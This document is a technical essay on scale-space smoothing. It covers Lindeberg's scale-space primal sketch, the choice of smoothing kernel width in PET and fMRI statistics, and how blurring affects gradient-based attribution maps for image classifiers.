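Splits and creations are the same two events in reverse, so a new peak and a new pass appear together as $t$ increases. In the earlier example of a narrow streak between two hills, a split occurs when smoothing wears down the streak and leaves the lower hill with its own peak. If the higher hill had a double top, the new peak would count as a creation. *The Relevance of Non-generic Events in Scale Space Models* (2002) credits Damon with proving that new peaks are expected in typical images and are not caused by noise or numerical errors.

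A program smooths the map at a finite number of kernel widths, so it has to match the blobs it finds at one width with those at the next. Peaks can drift quickly, but they rarely leave their own support region in one step, so the program can match blobs whose support regions overlap. If several blobs seem to merge at once, the program adds a scale in between and tries again, because an apparent triple merger in a typical map is really two mergers at nearby scales.

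### The highest point can jump without any event

Suppose the stove's broad patch in the kitchen map is slightly fainter than before, with a height of 0.3 instead of 0.4. The kettle's spot still has a height of 1, and the standard deviations are still 2 pixels for the spot and 10 pixels for the patch. After smoothing, the two are equally high when

$$\frac{4}{4+t}=\frac{30}{100+t},$$

which gives $t\approx10.8$, or σ ≈ 3.3 pixels. Both peaks then have a height of 0.27, and the highest point of the map switches from the kettle to the stove.

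None of the four events takes place at σ = 3.3 pixels. Both extremum paths continue through this scale, and neither peak has moved noticeably. The highest point jumps 100 pixels only because the lower of the two peaks has become the higher. The kettle's peak stays within a pixel of its original position up to σ = 25 pixels, and merges with the stove's blob at about σ = 30 pixels, after drifting a total of about 11 pixels towards the stove.

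The two examples need different remedies. Listing every peak, instead of only the highest, would give the same two places in the kitchen for any kernel width up to 25 pixels. This would not help with the two equal spots, because once they have merged, there is only one peak to list and it is in the wrong place. For those spots, we would have to trace the merged blob back to the two blobs it came from.

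Listing every peak also has a drawback, because real maps have a great many of them. For comparison, in a row of Gaussian white noise, where each pixel's value is drawn independently, a third of all pixels are local maxima. Lindeberg shows that smoothing with a kernel of σ pixels reduces the expected number per pixel to about $0.195/\sigma$, unless σ is very small. At σ = 4.5 pixels, a row of 224 pixels still has about ten smooth peaks, all of them produced by noise. We therefore need a way to decide which blobs deserve attention.

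### The scale-space primal sketch

Lindeberg's scale-space primal sketch is a tree of all the scale-space blobs in an image, with the events that connect them and a score for each blob. The score is based on the idea that a blob is more likely to matter if it is large, stands out clearly from its surroundings and persists over a wide range of scales.

Lifetime is the least obvious of these to measure. If we simply subtract the $t$ at which a blob appears from the $t$ at which it disappears, coarse blobs get enormous lifetimes. If we subtract the logarithms, any blob already present in the unsmoothed map has an infinite one. Lindeberg instead requires that a peak should have the same chance of disappearing in each small step along the scale axis, wherever the step is taken. This leads to effective scale,

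$$\tau(t)=\log\frac{p(0)}{p(t)},$$

where $p(t)$ is the average density of peaks at scale $t$ in a set of reference images. In two dimensions, $p(t)$ falls roughly as $1/t$ except at the finest and coarsest scales, so τ grows like the logarithm of $t$. At the finest scales, the pixel grid limits how many peaks there can be, which keeps every lifetime finite.

How long a spot lasts depends partly on how close its neighbours are. The kettle's spot is narrower than the two equal spots, but it lasts until σ = 30 pixels, while each of them lasts only until σ = 9.5 pixels. Lindeberg also found, in a photograph of a telephone and a calculator, that blobs caused by noise can survive for a long time where the brightness varies slowly, which is why the score also includes volume.

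The volume of a typical blob in pure noise changes with scale, so the raw volume $G$ has to be compared with what the reference images contain. If $m(t)$ and $d(t)$ are the mean and the standard deviation of the blob volumes in the reference images at scale $t$, then

$$z=\frac{G-m(t)}{d(t)},\qquad V=\begin{cases}1+z & z\ge0\\ e^{z} & z<0.\end{cases}$$

The exponential only keeps $V$ positive, and Lindeberg chose it because it gave reasonable results. The score is the sum of $V$ over the blob's lifetime:

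$$S=\int_{\text{appears}}^{\text{disappears}}V\,d\tau.$$

The program sorts the blobs by $S$ and draws each one at the scale where $V$ is greatest. In a photograph of toy blocks, the few blobs with scores far above the rest included the individual blocks. In the photograph of the telephone, the buttons appeared as separate blobs at fine scales and the whole keyboard as a single blob at a coarser scale. Lindeberg cautions that the output is only a hint that "there might be something there of about that size".

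This caution seems right to me only in part for attribution maps.

Ranking the blobs is not enough, because one of them will always come first. The method rescales the reference curves to fit the image's amplitude, so even a map of pure noise would have a highest-scoring blob, and multiplying all of a map's scores by a constant would not change the order.

A test with a known answer gives some idea of how far down the ranking can be trusted. In *Analysis of Brain Activation Patterns Using a 3-D Scale-Space Primal Sketch*, Lindeberg, Lidberg and Roland placed ten Gaussian blobs of random size and height in an image and added white noise. The six blobs with the largest volumes filled the top six places, though not in order of volume. The next four places held three noise patterns and only one real blob.

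The scale at which the method draws a blob can differ from the blob's own width. The blob that came first in this test had a variance of 45.6 square pixels, a standard deviation of 6.8 pixels, but the selected scale was $t=5.9$, or σ = 2.4 pixels. The difference comes from how the method normalises volume. Smoothing an isolated blob spreads it out without changing its total, while the typical volume of a noise blob grows with $t$, at least at coarser scales. The blob therefore stands out most shortly after the smoothing has removed the small peaks on top of it.

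### The primal sketch on brain images

The same paper applies the method to positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer to measure blood flow in the brain. Eight men felt one ellipsoid with the right hand while looking at another, and judged whether the shapes were identical. In the control condition, they looked at an empty shelf and moved the hand as if exploring an object. The paper analyses a three-dimensional $t$-image, which gives the average difference in blood flow between the conditions at each point, relative to its variability across subjects.

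Lindeberg and colleagues compared the blobs with the results of an established statistical method, which finds connected clusters of high values and uses simulated noise images to estimate the probability that each cluster is a false positive. This method listed 13 clusters, two of which were not significant by the usual standard. The 12 highest-ranked blobs covered 11 of the 13 clusters.

This agreement is weaker evidence about localisation than it sounds. The top blob, in the visual areas, had a volume of about 249,000 cubic millimetres, roughly 20 times the 12,500 or so of the corresponding cluster. Four of the 11 clusters counted as covered because they lay inside one of the two highest-ranked blobs, although they also appeared as separate, smaller blobs further down the ranking. The third-ranked blob, in the insula and claustrum, matched no significant cluster, and the statistical method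 gave the activity there a false-positive probability above 0.8. The region had been significant in another comparison, so the blob may have been real, but we can't tell from the ranking alone.

The paper states that its "significance" is not the probability of a false positive. It also presents the method as making almost no assumptions about the data, except that the structures are blob-like and that suitable reference images exist. The second requirement is substantial, because $p$, $m$ and $d$ all come from the reference images.

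The computer vision work used white noise as the reference, and the PET paper illustrates the calibration curves with 220 simulated white-noise volumes. For the brain images themselves, Lindeberg and colleagues made 20 noise $t$-images by subtracting repetitions of the same task from one another in different orders. This removes the effect of the task and leaves the scanner's noise and the ordinary variation between scans. The curves from these images differed greatly from those for white noise. They also differed from the curves for simulated images with the same spatial correlation as the real ones, especially at fine scales. Lindeberg and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking of the blobs depends on the choice of reference noise.

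Rosbacke, Lindeberg and Roland, in *Evaluation of using absolute vs. relative base level*, instead took the reference noise from the residuals left after fitting a statistical model to all the scans. They also measured a blob's volume from zero rather than from the pass that bounds it. Measuring from the pass makes sense for a photograph, where brightness has no natural zero, but a difference in blood flow does have one. Measuring from zero raised the scores of small blobs on top of larger ones, left the scores of isolated blobs about the same, and agreed better with a traditional statistical method. Integrated gradients also have a meaningful zero, so the same choice would arise for them.

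Even well-chosen noise images may not represent everything that is irrelevant in a map. In *Une description multi-échelles de la structure des images de différence*, Coulon, Bloch and colleagues applied a version of the primal sketch to scans of individual subjects. They describe a "cognitive noise" in such images, which consists of real differences in brain activity unrelated to the task. These differences have structure, as activations do, so a blob can stand out clearly from the scanner noise and still be irrelevant.

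A single attribution map has no repeated scans to subtract and no residuals. There is no evidence that the irrelevant part of the map behaves like white noise, although white noise is easy to generate.

### Choosing a scale for each blob

There is a simpler way of attaching a scale to a blob, which needs neither links between scales nor reference images. Lindeberg, in *Feature Detection with Automatic Scale Selection*, looks for the scale at which a feature gives its strongest response. For blobs, the response can be the Laplacian with its sign reversed, which is large where the map is higher than its surroundings. Derivatives shrink as smoothing increases, so the raw response would nearly always favour the finest scale. To compensate, each derivative is multiplied by σ, and the Laplacian, which consists of second derivatives, by $\sigma^2=t$. At the centre of a Gaussian blob of height $A$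 and standard deviation $s$, this gives

$$-t\,\nabla^2L=\frac{2A\,s^2\,t}{(s^2+t)^2}.$$

The response reaches its maximum, $A/2$, at $t=s^2$, where the kernel is as wide as the blob. If we double the map's size, the selected σ doubles and the maximum response stays the same.

This last property assumes that patterns differing only in size should count as equally strong. That suits photographs, where an object's size in the image depends on its distance from the camera. But in an attribution map whose scores add up to a change in the model's output, a blob twice as wide as another and equally high accounts for four times as much of that change, yet both get the same response.

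In the kitchen, the kettle's spot has a maximum response of 0.5, at σ = 2 pixels, and the stove's patch has one of 0.15, at σ = 10 pixels. Scale selection therefore ranks the kettle first without anyone choosing a kernel width. But the stove's patch contains 7.5 times as much of the map's total, so a ranking by volume, such as the primal sketch uses, would put the stove first. The rankings differ because one uses height and the other volume, not because of kernel width, since both methods cover all scales. How strongly either blob stands out from noise is a separate question.

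Reading the selected σ as the blob's width also assumes that the blob is roughly Gaussian. For a flat disc of radius $R$, the response at the centre is greatest at $\sigma=R/\sqrt2$, about 1.4 times the disc's standard deviation along either axis. A single σ can't describe the size of a long, thin structure, because its length and width differ.

The method does well on the two equal spots. The normalised response has one maximum over position and scale together on each spot, at about σ = 3 pixels, and none between them. At the midpoint, the response peaks over scale at about σ = 11 pixels, but at that width it is higher on either side, so the midpoint isn't a maximum over position. Scale selection therefore keeps the two pieces of evidence in their original places, whereas the highest point of a map smoothed at σ = 11 pixels would lie between them.

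## Kernel width in brain imaging

The primal sketch ranks blobs but doesn't determine how high a peak must be to count as more than noise. Researchers who map brain activity can determine this because they repeat their measurements, which lets them estimate the noise. They also choose a smoothing width for nearly every map they publish, and they now report how that choice affects the locations the maps mark.

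### From repeated scans to a map

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures a signal that rises with the oxygen level of the blood, and so with the activity of nearby neurons. The scanner records it every two seconds or so in each voxel, a box-shaped cell about 3 mm wide. In the standard analysis, as Tabelow, Polzehl and colleagues (2006), in *Analyzing fMRI experiments with structural adaptive smoothing procedures*, set it out, the series of measurements $Y$ in one voxel follows the model

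$$Y=X\beta+\varepsilon.$$

The columns of $X$ hold the expected response to the task and slow drifts in the signal. The coefficients β give the strength of each, and ε is noise. Least squares estimates the task's effect. The residuals, which are the measurements minus the fitted model, show how noisy the voxel is and so determine the standard error of the effect. The map's value in that voxel is the estimated effect divided by its standard error.

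A group study does this for every participant, aligns the effect maps to a common template and computes, in each voxel,

$$T=\frac{\bar e}{s/\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar e$ is the mean effect over $n$ people and $s$ is its standard deviation between them. If 16 people show a mean signal change of 0.5% with a standard deviation of 1%, then $T=0.5/(1/4)=2$. PET studies work in a similar way, with one difference image per person in place of a fitted time series.

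### Three reasons to smooth

Kernel widths in millimetres below are FWHM, so an "8-mm kernel" has a σ of 3.4 mm.

The most obvious reason for smoothing is to reduce noise, since averaging neighbouring voxels cancels part of it. Smoothing also helps with differences in anatomy. Even after alignment, the same function can sit several millimetres apart in two people's brains, and without smoothing their active spots may hardly overlap. But as the kernel widens, a voxel's own signal soon makes up little of its smoothed value. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* reports that neighbours contribute more than 90% of the smoothed signal once the kernel is at least twice as wide as a voxel.

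The remaining reason is statistical. A map in *Random field theory-based p-values* (Ostwald, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) has 161,103 voxels. If there were no effect anywhere, about 160 of them would still pass a threshold that noise passes one time in a thousand. Thresholds of this kind once produced apparent activity in a scan of a dead salmon. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of voxels, is too strict when neighbouring voxels have nearly the same value.

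Random field theory instead treats the map as a smooth random surface and asks how high its highest point would reach by chance. Let $Z$ be the map in units of the noise's standard deviation, $u$ a threshold and $V$ the volume of the brain. For a large volume, Worsley, Marrett and colleagues (1995), in *A Unified Statistical Approach for Determining Significant Signals*, give

$$P(\max Z\ge u)\approx\frac{V}{\text{FWHM}^3}\,\frac{(4\ln 2)^{3/2}}{(2\pi)^2}\,(u^2-1)\,e^{-u^2/2}.$$

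The right-hand side approximates the expected Euler characteristic of the region above $u$, which is roughly the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. At a high threshold the region nearly always has one piece or none, so the expected Euler characteristic is close to the probability that there is a piece. Taylor and Worsley (2012), in *Detecting sparse cone alternatives for Gaussian random fields*, call the approximation "extraordinarily accurate".

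The ratio $V/\text{FWHM}^3$ is the number of resolution elements, or resels, which are blocks one FWHM long on each side. A brain of 1,227 cubic centimetres contains about 150 resels at 20 mm and about 3,900 at 6.8 mm, so noise has fewer chances to produce a high peak in a smoother map. When the calculation also includes terms for the brain's surface, the highest noise peak exceeds 4.23 in 5% of experiments at 20 mm, and about 4.98 in 5% of experiments at 6.8 mm.

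The formula assumes that the map is smooth compared with its voxels, but most fMRI maps are not. Tierney, Clark and Carmichael (2016), in *Is Bonferroni correction more sensitive than Random Field Theory*, surveyed 137 fMRI studies and found an average kernel of 6.12 mm, about twice the voxel width. They estimated that some 80% of the studies smoothed too little for the theory. Too little smoothing makes the calculated threshold too strict because, as Telschow and Davenport (2024) explain in *Precise FWER Control for Gaussian Related Fields*, the highest voxel can't be higher than the highest point of the continuous surface passing through it. A researcher who wants the theory to hold therefore has a reason to widen the kernel that is unrelated to the size of the active region. Habit also matters, since the widths in the survey peaked at 8 mm, the default of SPM, the most common software.

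### The matched filter

One kernel width is best for detecting a single active region. *Searching Scale Space for Activation in PET Images* (Worsley, Marrett and colleagues, 1996) derives it from a simple model in $D$ dimensions. The signal is a Gaussian bump of height $h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_S$, and its position varies from person to person with standard deviation $\sigma_A$ along each axis. Each person's image also contains white noise, and a Gaussian kernel of standard deviation $\sigma_R$ smooths the signal and noise together.

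Averaging over many people whose bumps lie in slightly different places blurs the bump like another Gaussian kernel, so the three variances add. The height at the centre becomes

$$h\left(\frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_R^2}\right)^{D/2}.$$

For two dimensions and $\sigma_A=0$, this is the formula behind the kitchen example. Meanwhile the kernel averages the noise over a volume proportional to $\sigma_R^D$, which reduces its standard deviation in proportion to $\sigma_R^{-D/2}$. Averaging over $n$ people reduces it by a further factor of $\sqrt n$. Dividing the signal by the noise gives

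$$\text{SNR}\propto h\sqrt n\left(\frac{\sigma_S^2\,\sigma_R}{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_R^2}\right)^{D/2}.$$

In the group average, the bump has variance $a^2=\sigma_S^2+\sigma_A^2$. The part of the ratio that depends on the kernel is $\sigma_R/(a^2+\sigma_R^2)$, whose derivative has the sign of $a^2-\sigma_R^2$. The ratio therefore rises until $\sigma_R=a$ and then falls. The best kernel has the same width as the blurred bump, which is the matched-filter theorem for this case.

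A kernel $k$ times as wide as the best one keeps a fraction

$$\left(\frac{2k}{1+k^2}\right)^{D/2}$$

of the best signal-to-noise ratio. For a kernel of twice or half the right width, the bracket is 0.8. In three dimensions that leaves $0.8^{3/2}\approx0.72$, a loss of 28%. Because the ratio grows with $\sqrt n$, this is as bad as losing almost half the participants. In a flat image the loss is 20%.

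Differences in anatomy lower the ratio more. If $\sigma_A$ equals $\sigma_S$, even the best kernel gives a ratio 41% lower than it would with perfectly aligned brains, the same reduction that losing 65% of the participants would cause.

The model contains only one bump. When there are two, the kernel that makes something easiest to detect may be one that merges them.

### Searching over position and width

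Nobody knows the width of an active region in advance, and a brain may have several regions of different widths. So in 1994 Poline and Mazoyer proposed smoothing the map with many kernels and looking for maxima over both position and width. They had no valid threshold for this search, but Siegmund and Worsley supplied the theory for one a year later, and Worsley and colleagues turned it into a procedure for PET.

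Their test data came from a pain experiment in which nine people had a warm or painfully hot probe on the left forearm. The procedure takes the average difference map at the scanner's resolution of 6.8 mm and smooths it to twelve greater widths, each about 14% wider than the last, up to 34 mm. Since variances add, smoothing to a total width of $w$ mm requires an extra kernel of width $\sqrt{w^2-6.8^2}$ mm. Smoothing is linear, so it can be applied to the average map instead of to every scan.

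The next step restores the noise to unit variance at each width. If the noise has a Gaussian correlation, smoothing from 6.8 mm to $w$ multiplies its standard deviation by $(6.8/w)^{3/2}$, which is 0.09 at 34 mm. Dividing by this factor makes heights comparable across widths. The correlation of the noise in the PET images wasn't quite Gaussian, so Worsley and colleagues calculated the factor from the measured correlation.

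This rescaling ranks blobs differently from Lindeberg's scale selection. On a flat map with white noise, a bump of height $A$ and standard deviation $s$ reaches its greatest rescaled height at σ = $s$, where it is proportional to $As$. In the kitchen example, this gives 2 for the kettle's spot and 4 for the stove's patch, so the stove ranks first, whereas scale selection put the kettle first. The stove ranks higher here because a wide kernel cancels more noise, which is an advantage only if the map has noise of the assumed kind.

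The program then finds the maxima over all positions and widths. Each one comes with a location and an estimate of the region's width.

Finally, the threshold has to allow for the extra searching. For the whole brain it is 5.04, compared with 4.23 for a single 20-mm kernel. Signal-to-noise grows with the square root of the number of participants, so raising the threshold by 0.8 makes a signal about as hard to detect as losing 30% of them would. However, the threshold is only 0.06 higher than for a single 6.8-mm kernel, which is equivalent to losing 2.5% of the participants. Nearly all of the 0.8 increase therefore comes from searching at fine detail, where noise has the most chances to form a peak.

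Searching all the widths but keeping the 20-mm threshold of 4.23 would raise the expected number of false peaks in a brain with no effect from 0.05 to about 1.3, according to the formula of Worsley and colleagues.

As a check, they compared two sets of scans taken under the same warm condition. The highest peak was 4.45, and noise alone would produce a higher one 43% of the time. The result showed no sign of a problem, though one comparison can't establish the error rate. The original analysis had used a fixed width of 20 mm within slices and a smaller width between them. The comparison of hot with warm gave the following peaks, among others.

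| Region | Width at the maximum | P-value, search | P-value, fixed width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right somatosensory cortex and insula | 22.7 mm | below 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
| Right supplementary motor area | 22.7 mm | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| Right thalamus | 17.4 mm | 0.0012 | 0.0025 |
| Right posterior cingulate (decrease) | 15.2 mm | 0.082 | 0.0072 |
| Left anterior insula | 6.8 mm | 0.082 | far from significant |
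| Right caudate | 6.8 mm | 0.14 | no peak |

Worsley and colleagues count the two 6.8-mm regions as discoveries that the fixed kernel had smoothed away, but neither reaches the usual 5% significance level. At that level, the search finds three regions and the fixed kernel finds four, so these data only weakly support the view that searching detects more. The search does show how wide each region is, which a single kernel can't do.

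Each analysis also merged peaks that the other separated. In the posterior cingulate, the original fixed-kernel analysis had found a single peak midway between two sharp spots that the search found separately. In the somatosensory cortex and insula, the search found one broad peak where the original analysis had found two, about 2 cm apart.

Worsley and colleagues explain the second kind of merger with a simulation along a line. Two signals, each 9 mm wide and 18 mm apart, produced their highest maximum between them, at a kernel width of 34 mm. They state that this happens on average when two equal signals are less than 2.8 signal widths apart. That threshold is for one dimension. The same calculation gives about 1.8 widths in a flat image and 1.6 in a volume, because a wide kernel then covers more empty space around the signals. The two eyes in the earlier example are 2.5 widths apart, so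 this kind of search would keep them separate. For brain images, Worsley and colleagues advise rechecking every broad peak at narrower widths.

### From PET to fMRI

The mathematics applies to any Gaussian map, but fMRI noise differs greatly from voxel to voxel. Worsley and colleagues suggested dividing the unsmoothed data by each voxel's standard deviation and then smoothing to the narrowest reasonable width, such as 4 to 6 mm. They also noted that if the noise has equal variance and uniform smoothness at one width, it generally won't at another, so the theory can't hold exactly at every width. They considered a final width of more than five voxels adequate, which for 3-mm voxels means more than 15 mm, far wider than most fMRI studies use.

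Siegmund and Worsley, with Shafie and others, later extended the search to kernels that can also stretch and rotate, and applied it to fMRI. Most researchers still used one kernel, and many tested the size of a cluster of voxels above a threshold instead of the height of a peak. Worsley and colleagues had already warned that this does not replace a search over widths. A low threshold favours broad, faint regions and a high one favours small, sharp ones, so choosing a threshold biases the test towards regions of a certain size, as choosing a kernel width does.

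The choice of test also determines how precisely an effect can be located. In the 16-person example that Ostwald and colleagues analyse, the highest peak has $T=6.76$, below the 7.94 required for significance at the 5% level. The cluster around that peak, which has 665 voxels (about 5 cubic centimetres), is highly significant, but the test only supports an effect somewhere within it.

Cluster tests depend on the shape of the noise as well as its smoothness. In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) analysed resting scans of 396 healthy people as if the people had been doing a task. They drew random groups of 20 or 40, smoothed the scans with kernels of 4, 6, 8 and 10 mm, and counted how often three common software packages found any significant activity. The false positive rate should have been 5%. Tests of single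 voxels mostly stayed below that, but cluster tests reached 60% with a low cluster-defining threshold ($p=0.01$). A popular rule of thumb, $p=0.001$ plus a minimum volume of 80 cubic millimetres, gave at least one false cluster in 50% to 90% of analyses with all but one of the programs.

Eklund and colleagues traced the failure mainly to the assumption that correlation between voxels falls off like a Gaussian. In the real scans, the correlation had a much longer tail, so large clusters arose by chance more often than the theory predicted. Smoothing with a Gaussian kernel does not give the noise a Gaussian correlation if the noise was already correlated over long distances. False clusters were most common in the posterior cingulate and rarest in white matter, so a false finding can recur in the same place across studies.

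*Cluster failure* (2016), the published version, reached the same conclusions from 3 million analyses. A reply, *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, argued that cluster tests fail only with a low cluster-defining threshold and that random field theory had predicted this. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) added that the results depend heavily on the voxel size to which the software resamples the images.

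A permutation test avoids the assumption about shape. To compare two groups, it shuffles the group labels many times, recomputes the map and records the highest peak or largest cluster each time. These values show how large a peak or cluster can get by chance, given the real noise and smoothing. In the study by Eklund and colleagues, this kept the error rate near 5% for comparisons between groups, but not always for tests of a single group.

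Even if a test has the right error rate, it is a test of the smoothed signal, not the original. Telschow and Davenport point out that a significant voxel shows only that there is some signal in the area the kernel covers around it.

### What happens to the findings

Sacchet and Knutson (2013), in *Spatial smoothing systematically biases the localization of reward-related brain activity*, studied the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain that responds when people expect a reward. Grey matter produces most of the fMRI signal, and the nucleus accumbens has white matter around its front end and other grey matter next to its back end. They therefore predicted that wider kernels would make the activity appear further back.

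A meta-analysis covered 23 studies, with 320 participants in total, in which people anticipated winning money. Studies with wider kernels tended to report peaks further back in the brain ($r=-0.51$). The meta-analysis also compared pooled results from the ten studies with kernels under 6 mm and the nine with kernels over 7 mm. The wide-kernel peaks lay 4 mm further back on both sides, and the left peak had moved into the neighbouring putamen.

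Comparing published studies can't isolate the effect of kernel width. Knutson co-authored all ten narrow-kernel studies but only four of the nine wide-kernel ones, so other practices of one research group might explain part of the difference. To control for such differences, Sacchet and Knutson reanalysed the scans of 22 adults with seven kernel widths from 0 to 12 mm. The peak again moved toward the back of the brain as the width increased ($p<0.005$).

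Sacchet and Knutson, though, tracked the frontmost peak in or next to the nucleus accumbens. If a wide kernel removes the front peaks, the frontmost remaining peak will lie further back even if no peak has moved. From looking at the maps, they thought that the loss of front peaks explained more of the shift than movement did, which in scale-space terms means that the peaks had mostly disappeared rather than drifted.

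The shift can carry over into later work. *Ventral Striatal Activation During Reward Anticipation of Different Reward Probabilities* centred the regions it measured on the wide-kernel coordinates from this meta-analysis. This keeps the location consistent with the smoothing, but it also makes the definition of the region depend on the kernel.

In other studies, changing the kernel width can make whole findings appear or disappear. *Multi-study fMRI outlooks on subcortical BOLD responses in the stop-signal paradigm* (2025) compares trials in which people managed to hold back a response with trials in which they responded. With a 5-mm kernel, the map would have supported the conclusion that two small midbrain structures, the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area, are more active during stopping. With minimal smoothing, the map looked very different and its active regions were much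 smaller.

*Optimising neonatal fMRI data analysis* gives numbers for a similar comparison, in 15 infants who received a mildly painful stimulus:

| Kernel width (FWHM) | Significant voxels | Share of them in white matter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 14,484 | 13% |
| 3 mm | 66,984 | 18% |
| 5 mm | 140,389 | 21% |

White matter should show little activity of this kind, so the rising share suggests that signal is spreading out of the grey matter. But the unsmoothed map missed several regions that the researchers expected to respond, including the hippocampus and cerebellum. They settled on 3 mm as a compromise.

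Even a 4-mm kernel can shift peaks in the brain's motor areas by several millimetres, according to *Interpreting Intervention Induced Neuroplasticity with fMRI*. Researchers face the same trade-off when they blur the published peak coordinates of many studies to find where the studies agree. *Coordinate Based Meta-Analysis of Functional Neuroimaging Data Using Activation Likelihood Estimation* did this for 47 pain studies, with kernels 6 to 14 mm wide. The clusters broke up or vanished with narrow kernels and merged with wide ones.

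*On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds* (Carp, 2012) varied ten of the many choices in an fMRI analysis at once, including kernel width (4, 8 or 12 mm), on scans of 13 people doing a stopping task. Across the 6,912 combinations, the strongest activity in the left hemisphere appeared in 672 different places. Many of these were in the same few regions, but across both hemispheres the peaks fell in 69 of an atlas's 128 regions. The experiment doesn't show how much of this spread comes from the kernel, but kernel width changed the strength of activity most where the average activity was strongest, which is also where people look for the peak.

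In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020), seventy teams received the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions. They chose their own methods and answered nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular regions. No two teams used the same analysis, and their answers varied considerably. Teams with smoother final maps were more likely to report activity. The width of the kernel a team applied did not by itself predict whether it reported activity, probably because alignment and other steps also smooth the images. A stated kernel width therefore does not fully describe how smooth a map is.

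Researchers are now collecting data to separate these influences. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) released maps from 24 typical analyses of the same 1,080 people, including results for 1,000 groups of 50.

### One kernel or many

The best argument for a single kernel is that a researcher can fix it before seeing the data. In a survey of published studies, Carp found kernels from 3 to 12 mm, all acceptable by the standards of the field. Anyone who tries several and reports only the most favourable result raises the rate of false findings, and readers can't tell this from the paper. Fixing the kernel in advance prevents this, and doesn't require a higher threshold to correct for testing several kernels.

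A fixed kernel can also detect more than a search over widths, if the guess about width is roughly right. The formulas above give a rough idea of how close the guess must be. The search raises the threshold from 4.23 for a 20-mm kernel to 5.04, which is equivalent to a 16% loss of signal-to-noise. A fixed kernel loses that much when its width is wrong by a factor of about 1.6. So the 20-mm kernel does better than the search only for regions between about 12 and 33 mm wide.

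A 20 mm kernel is clearly too wide for small structures such as the nucleus accumbens or the midbrain nuclei, and no single kernel suits both these and a broad cortical region. Searching over widths solves this problem, and the threshold already accounts for the choice of width. Reporting results at many widths also shows when a peak has formed between two others, which a single map can't show.

Another option is to keep every analysis and combine them. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* (2025) does this with maps from 55 of the 70 teams. The approach assumes that all the analyses are valid. It also has to account for their shared data, which makes agreement among the 55 maps much weaker evidence than 55 independent confirmations would be.

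Tabelow and colleagues avoid a common kernel width. Their program starts with a very small neighbourhood around each voxel and gradually enlarges it, but gives no weight to neighbours whose estimated effects differ significantly from the voxel's own. Averaging therefore continues inside an active region and stops near its edge. In their examples, this reduced noise about as well as a Gaussian kernel and preserved the region's shape better. However, the method needs the standard errors to distinguish a real edge from a chance difference.

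A study can use a kernel chosen in advance to test for an effect with a known error rate. Repeating the analysis at narrower widths can then help localise the effect by showing whether the peak remains or splits into several.

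## Blurring a finished attribution map or computing it on a coarse grid

Blurring a finished attribution map is the same operation as smoothing a brain map, but the values being smoothed are different. The scores in a gradient map often switch between positive and negative from one pixel to the next, so much of the blur's effect comes from neighbouring scores cancelling out.

### Positive and negative scores cancel

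Suppose three neighbouring pixels in a row have the scores 4, −4 and 4, and all other pixels have a score of zero. If we blur the row with the weights ¼, ½, ¼ and also remove the signs, the result depends on which we do first. The table shows the three pixels and one neighbour on either side.

| Order of the steps | Resulting scores |
|---|---|
| Blur, then take absolute values | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Take absolute values, then blur | 1, 3, 4, 3, 1 |
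| Set negative scores to zero, then blur | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 |

The middle pixel has the lowest score in the first row and the highest in the second, so the two orders lead to opposite claims about it.

The order of the two steps changes what the map measures. With integrated gradients, blurring the signed scores first gives the net contribution of each neighbourhood. Here the three pixels contribute 4 in total, and the contributions around the middle one cancel exactly. Taking absolute values first measures how strongly the pixels act on the output in either direction, for a total of 12. Taking absolute values after the blur turns a dip below zero into a peak, and scale-space theory doesn't limit how many of these peaks appear.

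Cancellation can be very strong. If the scores vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a Gaussian blur reduces that standard deviation to about 0.28/σ, with σ in pixels. This is 0.06 at σ = 4.5 pixels and 0.004 at σ = 64 pixels. The blur doesn't reduce an average score that is constant across the neighbourhood, so a wide blur brings out areas where the average is slightly positive or negative. A matched filter in brain imaging works the same way, except that it cancels measurement noise, whereas blurring an attribution map cancels part of the exact gradient.

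### A test with four photographs

Rao and colleagues built test images for which they knew roughly where the evidence should be. Each image is a 448-pixel-wide 2 × 2 grid of photographs, and the network classifies each photograph with at least 99% confidence when that photograph is the only input.

In the first setting, the Grid Pointing Game, the network processes the whole grid, and the four photographs belong to different classes. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the photograph of the chosen class, so an evenly spread map scores 25%. This score can penalize an accurate map, because if the grid contains two breeds of dog, the network may use one dog as evidence for the other's breed.

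The second setting, DiFull, rules this out. The network processes each photograph separately, with its own classification head, so the other three cannot affect the score. Two opposite corners contain the same class, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling it.

In the Grid Pointing Game, integrated gradients and input times gradient did poorly at the pixel level. Positive scores were nearly as common outside the correct photograph as inside it. In DiFull, both methods were almost perfect, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. Grad-CAM, computed at the last convolutional layer, did well in the Grid Pointing Game, but in DiFull it also marked the second photograph of the same class, because it averages the gradient over the whole grid before weighting the feature maps.

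Rao and colleagues then blurred the pixel maps with Gaussian kernels of width $K$ pixels and σ = $K/4$. On VGG19, an older convolutional network, both methods improved as the kernel widened. At $K=257$, integrated gradients localised better than Grad-CAM, even though they explain the whole network and Grad-CAM explains only its last layers.

A small calculation shows how blurring can raise this score so much. Suppose the attribution values have a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, with an average of +0.02 in the correct photograph and −0.02 in the other three. Before blurring, about half the values in every photograph are positive, and the correct one gets 26% of the positive total. Blurring with σ = 64 pixels reduces the standard deviation to 0.004, so nearly all the remaining positive values are in the correct photograph and its share is close to 100%. The difference in averages was already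 present before blurring, but it had little effect on a score that counts only positive values.

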